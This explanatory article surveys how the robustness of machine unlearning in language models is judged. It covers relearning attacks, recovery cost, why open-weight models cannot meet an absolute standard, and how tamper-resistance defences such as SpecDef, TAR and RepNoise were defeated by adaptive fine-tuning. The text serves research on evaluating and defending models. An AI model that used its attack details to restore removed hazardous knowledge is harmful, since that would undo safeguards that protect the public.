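# Absolute and relative worst-case standards for judging whether unlearning is robust

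## What unlearning claims and how further training tests it

Machine unlearning methods aim to remove chosen knowledge, called the *target knowledge*, from a trained AI model while keeping its other abilities. Interest in unlearning began with privacy law, because a person who can make a company delete their records may also want the records' influence on the company's models removed. More recently, developers have wanted to use it for safety, to rid language models of knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. It is hard to judge from a model's answers whether the target knowledge is gone, so a common test is to train the model further and measure how fast the knowledge comes back.

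A language model consists of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. There are often billions of weights, and they start out random. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text in small batches and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the model's predictions on that batch. Each adjustment is called a training step. Fine-tuning applies the same process to an already trained model with much less text, usually of one kind, such as examples of helpful answers to questions.

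*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes knowledge as spread over many weights and entangled with other knowledge, so nobody can look up the weights that hold a fact and set them to zero. Pretraining a new model without the unwanted text would work, but at the scale of current models it is far too expensive to repeat for every deletion request. Unlearning aims to get the same result at low cost.

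### What a release of weights hands over

Many language models run only on their developer's computers, so the developer can filter what users send and receive, watch for misuse and close accounts. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that users of such a model can switch off any filter outside it and fine-tune the model on whatever they like, with no one monitoring them.

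The developer also cannot take back a model once its weights are published. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI returned to the previous version. It cannot do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues report has over 3 million downloads a month. Before publishing weights, a developer therefore has to consider every version that other people might make from them, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) includes this in its risk analysis.

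Unlearning looks attractive for open weights because a user can delete a filter, which is a separate program, whereas knowledge missing from the weights themselves is missing from every copy of them.

Most unlearning methods need two bodies of text. The *forget set* carries the target knowledge, and the *retain set* stands for everything the model should still be able to do. One simple method, gradient difference, trains the model to predict the forget set worse and the retain set well, both at once. As Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write it, training minimises

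$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}},$$

where each term on the right measures prediction error on one of the two sets and $\alpha$ sets how much the retained abilities count.

### A test for hazardous knowledge

Testing whether a method worked requires a measure of the target knowledge. For biology, researchers usually use WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions. Li and colleagues reported 1,520, but later work uses a smaller set, and *ICCU* (2026) reports 1,273.

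The questions are a proxy because a public test of truly dangerous knowledge would itself spread that knowledge. They cover material that leads up to it, borders on it or forms a component of it. Li and colleagues had some evidence that the proxy works. They withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and the two models they tested scored about as well on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. Li and colleagues also say that a high score does not make a model dangerous, since answering questions is a long way from carrying out a plan.

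Blind guessing scores 25% on WMDP's biology questions, but a model can score well above that without knowing any biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore also scored models on the 868 questions left after dropping those that three other models could answer from the options alone. The 25% line is better understood as a floor. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses it that way for WMDP's cybersecurity questions, on the reasoning that a model actually retrained without the hazardous text would probably score at or above it.

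### Suppression and removal

Li and colleagues also proposed an unlearning method that shifts the model's internal activity on hazardous text in a direction meant to represent a novice. On Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, the method cut the WMDP-Bio score from 65.5% to 29.3%. The score on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, fell only slightly, from 58.5% to 57.0%.

That score looks like success, but they also tested the model in other ways. They trained simple classifiers to read the right answers off the model's internal activity, and these did only slightly better than chance. On a larger model, Yi-34B, they ran an automated search for wording that would draw out an answer to one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. The search succeeded within 50 steps on the original model but was still getting gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500. In an appendix, they fine-tuned an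 unlearned model on cybersecurity text, and its score on the cybersecurity questions came back. They concluded that their method does not prevent relearning once the weights are public.

A score of 29% is consistent with two different states of the model. In *suppression*, the knowledge is still in the weights, but something keeps it out of the answers. In *removal*, nothing is left in the weights that would make the knowledge easier to recover. A test at release can't distinguish the two because it measures only the model's answers, which are bad in both cases. Deeb and Roger say most unlearning evaluations have this problem because they measure a model's tendency to use its knowledge and so miss hidden knowledge.

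Some results point directly to suppression. Shankar and colleagues describe an experiment in which Łucki and colleagues intervened on an unlearned model's internal activity without changing any weights. This brought its WMDP-Bio accuracy to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Nobody had taught the model any biology in between, so the knowledge must have been there all along. Bringing out what the weights already hold is called *elicitation*, as opposed to *teaching*, which adds new knowledge.

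*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) gives a clearer example on a small scale. After an edit to its weights, a model no longer produced a planted secret. A single training step on the secret brought it back to a probability above 90%, but fifty steps on ordinary text from the same domain, without the secret, did not bring it back. A suppressed model can therefore look stable under further training until that training includes the suppressed content.

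The release-day score can also hide differences between methods. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares models from two versions of a method that had almost exactly the same scores after unlearning. After identical further training, one version's models consistently scored lower than the other's.

Shankar and colleagues count a method as going beyond suppression only if it produces a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. None of the gradient-based methods they reviewed met this standard.

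### A relearning attack, step by step

A *relearning attack* is further training of an unlearned model to bring back the target knowledge. The attacker starts with the released weights and trains on text that contains this knowledge, often some or all of the forget set, testing the model at intervals. Plotting test accuracy against training steps gives a curve that starts at the model's score on release. A steep early climb suggests that the model still held the knowledge. A slow climb may mean that the model is learning the material afresh, though it has other possible causes.

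Researchers run this test at very different scales. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), the forget set is a tenth of the dataset and the attack trains on a random tenth of that, or 1% of the data. O'Brien and colleagues went much further, training for about 10,000 steps on roughly 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Most published unlearning methods fail long before that. According to Casper and colleagues, dozens of steps have repeatedly been enough to undo the unlearning, and the best results that have held up under outside testing lasted several hundred steps.

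The rebound can be large. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested Zephyr-7B after each of two unlearning methods had reduced its WMDP accuracy to near chance. Relearning restored 28 percentage points of accuracy after one method and 27 after the other.

In the same work, another method had damaged Zephyr so badly that it scored 26% on general questions too. The relearning attack raised its score on the target questions by about 17 points, but also raised its general score to about 55%. The extra training had partly restored the model's ability to read questions, which improves scores on every subject. The retain score therefore needs its own curve next to the one for target knowledge, so that readers can distinguish an attack that repairs the model from one that recovers hidden knowledge.

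### Recovery cost

A curve is awkward to compare with another curve, so it helps to boil it down to one number. Fix a level of accuracy and ask how many steps the attack takes to get there. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, do this formally, with prediction error in place of accuracy: the time for one attack is the first step at which the error falls to a stated threshold, and the time for a family of attacks is that of the fastest attack in it. Put in terms of accuracy and of cost in general, the *recovery cost* of a model with weights $\theta$ is

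$$C_a(\theta) = \min_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \{\, \text{cost}(A) : \text{attack } A \text{ brings accuracy to at least } a \,\}.$$

Here $a$ is the stated accuracy and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of allowed attacks. If no allowed attack reaches $a$, the cost is infinite. The unit can vary, and Casper and colleagues mention tokens, steps, computing and effort. A claim about recovery cost means little without the accuracy level, the allowed attacks and the unit. Rosati and colleagues, for instance, count only training steps, and note that any preparation the attacker does beforehand must be counted separately.

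For example, suppose a model scored 65% on WMDP-Bio before unlearning, and one relearning attack on the unlearned model gives this curve.

| Training steps | Accuracy on WMDP-Bio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 28% |
| 50 | 34% |
| 100 | 43% |
| 200 | 55% |
| 400 | 61% |
| 800 | 63% |

If the level is 60%, the first row at or above it is the one for 400 steps, so this attack needs 400 steps, give or take the spacing of the tests. A level of 40% gives 100 steps, but it is a poor choice because a model that had learned only to prefer long answers would also reach it. The curve never reaches 65%, which shows only that this attack needs more than 800 steps to reach that level.

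Because the recovery cost is defined as a minimum, if a second attack with different training settings reaches 60% after 150 steps, the recovery cost is at most 150 and the first curve no longer affects it. Any successful attack gives an upper bound on the recovery cost, but failed attacks don't give a lower bound, because someone may yet find an attack that needs fewer steps. For example, Deeb and Roger tested a model designed to resist fine-tuning. After a wide search over training settings, they got its accuracy as high as fine-tuning got the original model's.

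Even an exact count of the training steps needed for recovery, say 400, does not show whether the information was hidden or gone. For this reason, Deeb and Roger name the lack of a reliable baseline as the main problem with relearning tests. Suppression can even produce a high count. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained small networks on an artificial grammar, fine-tuned them until they stopped using some of its rules, and then trained them on the full grammar again. For the simplest layer of rules, relearning took longer than learning from random weights, because training first had to undo the suppression.

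Judging whether unlearning is robust requires a standard for how much effort it should take to recover the unlearned knowledge. Some would not call unlearning robust if any finite effort could recover the knowledge. Others compare that effort with what it would take to teach the material to a model that never learned it, or to get the same knowledge from another source.

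## The absolute standard and why no open-weight model can meet it

The strictest standard for unlearning is also the simplest. Under the *absolute standard*, unlearning is robust only if no attack, whatever its cost, brings the target knowledge back. If $\mathcal{A}$ contains every attack that anyone could carry out, the recovery cost has to be infinite:

$$C_a(\theta) = \infty.$$

The accuracy level $a$ should be no higher than the model's score before unlearning. Otherwise, an attack might fail to reach $a$ because this kind of model never scores that high, rather than because of the unlearning.

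### Which attacks, and compared with what

"Worst-case" and "absolute" describe separate choices. Any claim about recovery cost is a worst-case claim because recovery cost is a minimum over attacks, and how wide the worst case is depends on which attacks $\mathcal{A}$ includes. Whether the standard is absolute or relative depends on what the evaluator compares that minimum with.

| Standard | What the recovery cost must be |
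|---|---|
| Absolute | Infinite |
| Fixed-budget | More than a stated budget $B$ |
| Never-trained | At least the recovery cost of a *never-trained model*, one trained in the same way but without the data that carries the target knowledge |
| Alternative-source | At least the cost of getting the same knowledge elsewhere |

All four standards can use the same set of attacks. Suppose the shortest successful attack takes 150 steps on an unlearned model and 140 on a never-trained model. The unlearned model then meets the never-trained standard in the worst case over all attacks, but it fails the absolute standard.

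A model can also have an infinite recovery cost against a narrow set of attacks and a tiny one against a wider set. A toy model from Rosati and colleagues shows how far apart the two can be. It has two weights, $p$ and $q$, and outputs $pqx$, where $x$ is either 1 or −1. The knowledge to recover is that the output should equal $x$, so the prediction error is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(pq-1)^2.$$

Suppose unlearning leaves both weights at zero. The output is then always zero, so it carries no information about $x$. Ordinary training moves each weight in proportion to the slope of the error, which is $(pq-1)q$ for $p$ and $(pq-1)p$ for $q$. Both slopes are zero, so training never changes the weights, and this attack fails however long it runs. But an attacker who holds the weights can set $q=1$ before training. The output is still zero, and the slope for $p$ is now −1, so one training step of size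 1 takes $p$ to 1 and the error to zero.

Large models show a milder version of this. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) relearned WMDP-Bio on versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B that various defences had altered. They varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The version altered by TAR, a method built to resist fine-tuning, scored only 31% after 510 steps at the lowest learning rate but passed 60% after about 66 steps at ten times that rate. Someone who had tried only the lowest rate could have reported that the model was very robust.

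### The impossibility argument

Four premises are enough to show that no open-weight model meets the absolute standard:

- The attacker can change the weights.
- The model's architecture, meaning its layers and how they connect, can hold the target knowledge. In other words, some setting of the weights reaches accuracy $a$.
- Some training procedure finds such a setting, at worst by starting again from random weights.
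- The attacker has the data which that procedure needs.

Let $S_a$ be the cost of training this architecture from random weights until it reaches accuracy $a$. An attacker can always throw away the released weights, fill the model with random numbers and run that training. The cost is $S_a$ whichever weights the developer released, because the attacker has discarded them. This attack belongs to $\mathcal{A}$, and $C_a$ is the minimum over $\mathcal{A}$, so

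$$C_a(\theta) \le S_a < \infty \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

Recovery therefore never takes more resources than training from scratch. This limit holds for every unlearning method, and also for a model that never learned the material. Since even perfect removal fails the absolute standard, the standard can't distinguish good unlearning from bad.

The bound is very loose as a practical estimate, since training a large model from scratch costs far more than most attackers could pay. The argument doesn't show whether a particular unlearned model would take ten steps or ten million to break.

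Casper and colleagues draw the same conclusion about safeguards in general. They write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so tamper resistance can at most make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". They think it is still unclear whether anyone can build in enough resistance to meaningfully hinder misuse.

### Testing the premises

By definition, an attacker can change the weights of an open-weight model, and a developer can prevent this only by releasing the model in some other form. The developer could lock the model to secure hardware, or encrypt it so that only the developer can prepare inputs for it. Casper and colleagues discuss both options but don't count either as an open-weight release in the usual sense, because users can't run the full model independently. Existing systems for running encrypted models also handle only tens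 of millions of weights, while current language models have billions.

The developer has usually shown that the architecture can hold the knowledge, because the same architecture held it before unlearning. A developer could try to avoid this by releasing a smaller network, but attackers can also change the architecture, for instance by adding layers.

Pretraining likewise shows that some training procedure works. Whether one that uses much less compute also works is less obvious, because fine-tuning can be surprisingly bad at teaching facts. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about sport and weather events in 2024, after the model's training data ended. They made 40 passes through the articles using LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small number of added weights. The model answered only 11%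 of questions about the articles correctly. When they used similar fine-tuning to teach a tone of voice instead, another model could match responses to the intended tones with 96% accuracy.

The researchers looked for the cause in a larger set of experiments. Question-and-answer pairs taught facts far better than articles did, even when both contained the same amount of information and even when the test was to fill in a gap in an article. Numbers were harder to teach than other facts. Accuracy also dropped as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, although the researchers increased the training data in proportion.

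An attacker who trains an unlearned model on raw scientific papers might therefore fail, while one who first rewrites the papers as questions and answers would succeed. Even a model that can pass a quiz may not be enough for the attacker, since Zhao and colleagues found that models struggled to use newly taught facts in multi-step reasoning. These limits affect how much effort recovery takes and what level of recovery is worth measuring, but they don't make recovery impossible. The experiments used fairly small datasets, and Zhao and colleagues expect fine-tuning on the scale of further pretraining to behave differently.

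Only the premise about data can fail. Suppose the target knowledge is a customer's home address, which appeared in the training data and nowhere else the attacker can look. If unlearning truly removed the address, the attacker has nothing to train on and can only guess it, however much computing power they have. A model can meet the absolute standard against this attacker. An attacker who already has the address could put it back into the model, but would gain nothing.

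Hazardous science is usually a different case, because much of the relevant material is in textbooks and papers. An attacker who has to collect it first spends additional resources $D$, and the bound becomes $C_a(\theta) \le D + S_a$, which is still finite. $D$ is hard to estimate in practice. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much the need for training data holds attackers back, and they list as an open problem whether models can learn dangerous abilities from harmless-looking text. If models can, an attacker might not need the target data at all.

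Lacking the data also does not prevent an attacker from eliciting suppressed knowledge, since other text may be enough to bring it out. Some tests therefore withhold the answers from the attacker.

### Models built to resist training

The main objection to the argument is that starting from random weights is a poor model of what attackers do. Attackers want to use the released weights because someone else has paid for the pretraining. If a developer could make those weights useless as a starting point for harmful training, attackers would have to pay for pretraining themselves, and most couldn't afford to. *Immunization* aims to do this by altering a model before release so that later training towards a chosen harmful goal is slow or fails.

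*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) defines two levels of resistance. The defender picks a measure of harmfulness and the highest acceptable value, $\phi$. A model has *strong resistance* if harmful training never raises its harmfulness above $\phi$, however many steps the attacker takes. It has *weak resistance* if training eventually does, but only after more steps than the attacker is able to run.

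Strong resistance is weaker than the absolute standard, so it doesn't contradict the impossibility argument. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues assume an attacker who has enough data but can't afford to train a large model from scratch, and they consider only supervised fine-tuning, in which the attacker trains the model on example prompts and responses. Strong resistance therefore means that no attack from a restricted set succeeds, however long it runs, as with the toy model when both weights are zero. This is a coherent goal, but the value of a claim to have reached it depends on how realistic the restriction is. In *Representation Noising* (2024), Rosati, Wehner and colleagues set a finite aim for a defence, which is to maximise the minimum number of steps that a successful attack needs.

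Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tried to raise that number with a method they call SpecDef. It makes the error extremely sensitive to small changes in the weights while leaving the model's outputs the same. A training step of ordinary size then overshoots, so the attacker has to take smaller steps and more of them.

For example, suppose a layer multiplies its input by a single weight $w$. The defender replaces it with two layers, one that multiplies by $u = \alpha w$ and one that multiplies by $v = 1/\alpha$, so together they still multiply by $w$. But if $\alpha$ is 10,000, changing $v$ by only 0.001 shifts the output by $10w$ times the input, which is ten times the original output. A learning rate low enough to prevent this may be too low for the model to learn anything. The real method does the same with a layer's whole matrix of weights, enlarging the directions in which the matrix stretches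 its input most.

This works very well against an attacker who doesn't adapt. The researchers applied SpecDef to a Llama model that had already gone through unlearning. Without SpecDef, relearning raised the model's WMDP-Bio accuracy above 60% within 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With $\alpha$ at 10,000, training wrecked the model's general language ability within about a dozen steps at every learning rate tested, and its WMDP-Bio accuracy stayed near 20%. Three training algorithms that were more sophisticated also failed once $\alpha$ was large enough. Before any attack, the model scored about as well on general tests with SpecDef as without it.

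An attacker who knows about the defence can undo it. In the single-weight example, multiplying $u$ by $v$ gives back $w$, and Rosati, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could merge the added layers in this way. They also prove a more general result, which doesn't depend on finding the matching layers. The attacker can split one huge factor among several new layers. A factor of a million, for instance, becomes three factors of 100. In general, splitting a factor $M$ over $k$ layers leaves each with

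$$M^{1/k}.$$

To bring every factor down to a manageable size $c$, the attacker needs $k = \log M / \log c$ layers. If the defender raises $M$ from a million to a trillion, the attacker only has to double $k$.

The experiments support this. With one layer of the Llama model defended at $\alpha = 10^6$, training broke down when the attacker added one layer. When the attacker added two, the model reached 60% in about 100 steps, compared with 80 steps for a model without the defence. Defending every layer makes the attack require a larger model. For a small model with 360 million weights, undoing $\alpha = 10^5$ required a model about four times as large as the defended one, and undoing $\alpha = 10^7$ required one about ten times as large.

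The proof covers defences that slow convergence. It assumes that the training data are bounded and that the parts of the network between the weight matrices don't greatly amplify their inputs. Under these assumptions, a defence can raise the sensitivity without limit only through the weight matrices, which the attacker can always split. The result may not apply to a defence that works by some other means, but the bound from training from scratch still would. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues recommend SpecDef for preventing accidental misuse, but rule out its whole class as a guarantee of security against a determined attacker.

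*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) adds a second way of slowing training. Its method, BECON, makes the error on harmful data nearly flat around the released weights, so that each training step has little slope to follow. BECON also makes the curvature very uneven. The condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, measures this unevenness, and a high $\kappa$ tends to slow training.

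Their mathematical bounds assume that the error curves upwards in every direction at every point, with a lowest value $L^*$, and that the attacker uses the whole dataset at every step. The error of a real language model doesn't have so simple a shape. Even if it did, the attack would eventually succeed. With a well-chosen learning rate, their upper bound on the remaining error after $t$ steps becomes

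$$L_t - L^* \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t (L_0 - L^*).$$

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero for any finite $\kappa$. The gap falls to 1% of its starting size within about 4,600 steps when $\kappa$ is 1,000, and within about 4.6 million steps when $\kappa$ is a million. This kind of immunization can therefore delay an attacker by many steps, but only by a finite number.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran relearning attacks on WMDP-Bio, using Zephyr-7B. After ordinary unlearning, three passes over the attack data raised accuracy from 26% to 51%. With BECON added, accuracy stayed at 26%. An attack with 60 training examples raised accuracy to 63% after ordinary unlearning and to 36% with BECON. BECON made unlearning more robust to these attacks, but they were much smaller than the 10,000-step attacks that O'Brien and colleagues used.

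Nguyen and colleagues tested larger attacks on a related problem, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B to give harmful answers. The BECON model's share of harmful answers was 3% after 10 passes over the data, 27% after 20 and 50% after 50. After 100 passes, the shares for BECON and two older defences were all between 52% and 56%. They conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning "rather than preventing it".

### The fixed-budget standard

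Since every defence gives way at some cost, a natural response is to ask only that the cost be high. Under the *fixed-budget standard*, no attack within a stated budget $B$ may bring the target knowledge back, so

$$C_a(\theta) > B.$$

Some open-weight models can meet the standard of weak resistance and others can fail it, whereas none can meet the absolute standard.

The result depends on the chosen budget. If a developer accepts up to 10% harmful answers, BECON meets that limit in the tests on Llama-2-7B with a budget of 10 passes over the data but exceeds it with a budget of 20, even though the released model is the same.

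Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also attacked a Llama-3.1-8B that had not undergone unlearning. It started at 48% on WMDP-Bio and took about 10 steps to pass 60% at the highest learning rate. So with the level at 60% and a budget of only a few steps, a model that nobody had tried to make safe might meet the standard. With a budget above $S_a$, every model would fail, including one that had never seen the target knowledge. The right budget is presumably somewhere in between, but the standard doesn't specify where.

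A budget in training steps can also seem more demanding than it is. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A model that withstands 5,000 steps might stop someone who is just curious, but would hardly hinder a funded group. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues argue that even much higher costs would deter attackers with little skill or money but not a state weapons programme. Choosing $B$ therefore means deciding which attackers matter and how much they can spend.

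Even once people agree on a budget, it is hard to show that a model meets it, because testers can try only some of the attacks within it. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers who propose defences often report that their methods resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, far more than outside testing has confirmed. One likely reason is that defences overfit to the attacks their designers had in mind. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this in four immunization methods, mostly for image models, in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*. When they changed one part of the attack at a time, such as the harmful data or the fine-tuning method, protection dropped substantially, and in many cases the immunized model relearned the harmful ability almost as well as an unprotected one.

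Better testing would make a fixed-budget claim more believable, but the developer would still need a reason from outside the standard to justify the budget. If the developer chooses 10,000 steps because a never-trained model would need that many to learn the same material, the justification depends on the comparison with the never-trained model, and the budget should change whenever someone finds a faster way to teach that model.

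## What adversarial examples teach about unlearning, and where the comparison fails

Research on image classifiers has long used a worst-case standard that limits the attacker, and in that field there is an independent reason for the limit. An *adversarial example* is an input designed to make a model go wrong. In the best-known kind, the attacker changes the pixels of a correctly labeled image so slightly that people see the same picture, but the classifier gives it a different label. Unlearning researchers have borrowed a definition and a training method from this work, and have repeated some of its mistakes.

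### A bounded change to an image

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small images in ten classes. A photograph of a cat from this collection has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Suppose an attacker may raise or lower each number by up to 8, so a value of 200 can become anything from 192 to 208. People would still see a cat in every resulting image, so "cat" remains the right label. A classifier that labels even one of these images "dog" has made a mistake.

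Let $x$ be the image, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ the change and $\epsilon$ the limit on the size of the change. *Robust accuracy* is the share of images that the classifier $f$ labels correctly under every allowed change:

$$R = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\, f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for all } \|\delta\| \le \epsilon \,\big].$$

If a classifier gets 94 of 100 images right, but for 50 of those some allowed change to the image would make it misclassify them, its robust accuracy is 44%. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that this measure takes the worst case over changes to each image but then averages over images.

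Researchers can't test every possible change to an input, so they search for one that makes the classifier fail, usually by following the gradient of its error. The search may miss such a change, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound that a better search can only lower. Measurements of the effort needed to recover unlearned knowledge are also upper bounds.

### A definition of robust unlearning

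Xuan and Li (2025), in *RUB*, a set of tests for unlearning in image models, define robust unlearning in terms of changes to the input. Let $f$ be the original model and $f_u$ the unlearned one. For a classifier, unlearning is robust if, for every image $x$ in the forget set,

$$\|f_u(x+\delta) - f(x)\| > \tau \quad \text{for all } \|\delta\| < \epsilon,$$

where $\tau$ is the smallest difference in output that counts as forgetting. In other words, no small change to a forgotten image may bring back the original model's answer. The unlearned model must also still behave like the original on the retain set. The attacker can study the weights of both models but can't alter them.

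A model never trained on the removed data can meet this standard. Xuan and Li removed whole classes from image classifiers and measured how often the classifiers still labelled images of those classes correctly. On CIFAR-10, a classifier retrained without the class scored 0%, even when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 or 16. An unlearning method called $\ell_1$-sparse also scored 0% at first, but rose to 98% under changes of up to 8. Another method, SalUn, rose from 0% to only 7%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, SalUn rose from 6% to nearly 100%, while the retrained classifier stayed at 0%.

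For models that generate images, Xuan and Li drop the limit on the input because only the output matters. This makes the definition much harder to satisfy, since an unlimited input can contain the answer. A language model that can copy text will repeat a paragraph from its prompt whether or not it ever learned the paragraph. Even a model never trained on the data to be forgotten might therefore fail. Xuan and Li could not check this on retrained image generators because retraining would have cost too much.

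Their results with small changes are easier to interpret. They tested a model that fills in missing parts of pictures and scored its output, with a lower score meaning closer to real images. On the classes to be forgotten, one unlearning method raised the score from 103 to 306. Changes of up to 8 per colour value brought it back to 114, and unlimited changes brought it to 110. Since small changes recovered nearly all of the lost quality, the model had most likely kept the ability to draw these classes.

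### Training against the worst nearby weights

A common defence against adversarial examples is *adversarial training*, in which the developer repeatedly finds the worst allowed change to each training image and trains the classifier to label the changed image correctly. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, apply the same idea to a model's weights. Their training objective is

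$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho}\ \ell_f(\theta+\delta) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, and $\delta$ is now a change to the weights. The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model has forgotten, $\ell_r$ measures error on the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets how much that error counts. The inner maximum finds the weights within distance $\rho$ of $\theta$ at which the most knowledge returns. The outer minimum chooses $\theta$ so that little knowledge returns even at those weights.

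Solving the inner problem exactly would be expensive, so the method takes one step of length $\rho$ straight up the slope of the forget loss. For small $\rho$, this amounts to minimising

$$\ell_f(\theta) + \rho\,\|\nabla \ell_f(\theta)\|_2$$

in place of $\ell_f$ alone. Training therefore penalises a steep slope as well as a high loss, and the model ends up in a flatter region. The general technique is called *sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM), and its inventors meant it to help models do well on new data.

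Fan and colleagues added SAM to negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method that treats the forget set as examples of bad answers. They then had the model relearn the hazardous biology with one pass over a few examples from the forget set. The table gives Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP-Bio.

| Relearning examples | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% |
| 20 | 43% | 30% |
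| 40 | 61% | 50% |
| 60 | 63% | 55% |

SAM lowered the score on MMLU, the general exam, from 44% to 42%. It also helped against prompts written to draw out the forgotten knowledge, even though training had varied only the weights. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) applies SAM to models that handle both images and text.

SAM did make unlearning more robust, but the attacks used very few examples. Sixty were enough to restore most of what the SAM model had unlearned, so in this test the method delays relearning by a few dozen examples at most.

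### The attacker moves second

Gilmer and colleagues ask whether the attacker or the defender has to commit first. If the attacker does, the defender can collect samples of the attack and train a model to handle them. Research on small changes to images usually assumes the case that is harder for the defender, who builds the model before the attacker looks for its weaknesses.

Open-weight developers are always in the harder case, because their updates cannot reach the copies that attackers already hold. The designers of a spam filter can respond to each new trick with an update.

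Testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks gives little evidence of how it would hold up against an attacker who adapts to it. Gilmer and colleagues report that by 2018, Nicholas Carlini, David Wagner and Anish Athalye had shown between them that 18 published defences against adversarial examples were weaker than first reported. Unlearning evaluations often assume an even weaker attacker. Shankar and colleagues say most published evaluations consider an attacker who can send prompts but has no access to the weights.

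Gilmer and colleagues also describe a warning sign they call *hardness inversion*, in which a defence appears to do better against a strictly more powerful attacker. The stronger attacker could always copy the weaker one, so such a result means the stronger attack was badly chosen or badly run.

### Re-running the tests of two defences

The same thing happened with defences for open-weight models. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined RepNoise, the method from *Representation Noising*, and TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024.

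TAR first trains the model so that hazardous text produces random internal activity. It then simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that these attacks fail, a method closely related to adversarial training. Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against 28 "adversaries", most of them fine-tuning runs with different settings, and reported that it withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

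Qi and colleagues used the original software to repeat three of the original attacks on the published TAR model, whose accuracy on WMDP-Bio was about 25%. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each 1,000-step attack five times, shuffling the training data differently each time. For all three attacks, the best run raised accuracy above 60%, close to its level before unlearning. The originally reported figures were within the range of the new runs, so they were genuine results, but chance had a large effect on them.

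RepNoise failed in the same way. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples, but their software kept the data in a fixed order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran the fine-tuning five times at each of three learning rates. At two of those rates, the worst run produced a model about as harmful as one without the defence.

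Other small changes to the evaluation also affected the results. Attacks on both defences became more reliable when a widely used training program replaced the researchers' own. The accuracy of an early version of TAR rose from about 25% to over 45%, without any attack on its weights, when Qi and colleagues put the test questions into the model's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o read its answers. A later version fixed this but was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

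Qi and colleagues also worked out why some attacks on TAR had failed. The first few training steps produced very large gradients, which probably caused large, damaging weight changes. The defence seemed to depend on the attacker's training being unstable at the start. Once they adapted the evaluation to this weakness, the model's accuracy largely recovered in every run.

The original TAR results contained a warning sign. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that one attack largely broke the defence when it trained only LoRA's added weights, but did worse when it trained all the weights. An attacker who can change every weight can also make any change that LoRA makes, so this looks like hardness inversion and suggests that the attack on all the weights was a poor one.

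This was easy to miss because the main figure was an average over all 28 attacks. Only two used LoRA, while 20 were variations of one approach on one dataset. Suppose that 26 attacks leave a model at 25% and two bring it to 65%. The average is about 28%, which looks like excellent protection, although anyone who uses either of the two successful attacks recovers the knowledge.

Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may still hinder some attackers. They want developers to state exactly what a defence withstands, and they give the example of burglary ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe resists an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. This fixed-budget claim is useful to a buyer who knows how long the police take to arrive.

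### What a successful attack means

The comparison has worked well so far because it has concerned how to look for attacks. It is less reliable for interpreting a successful one.

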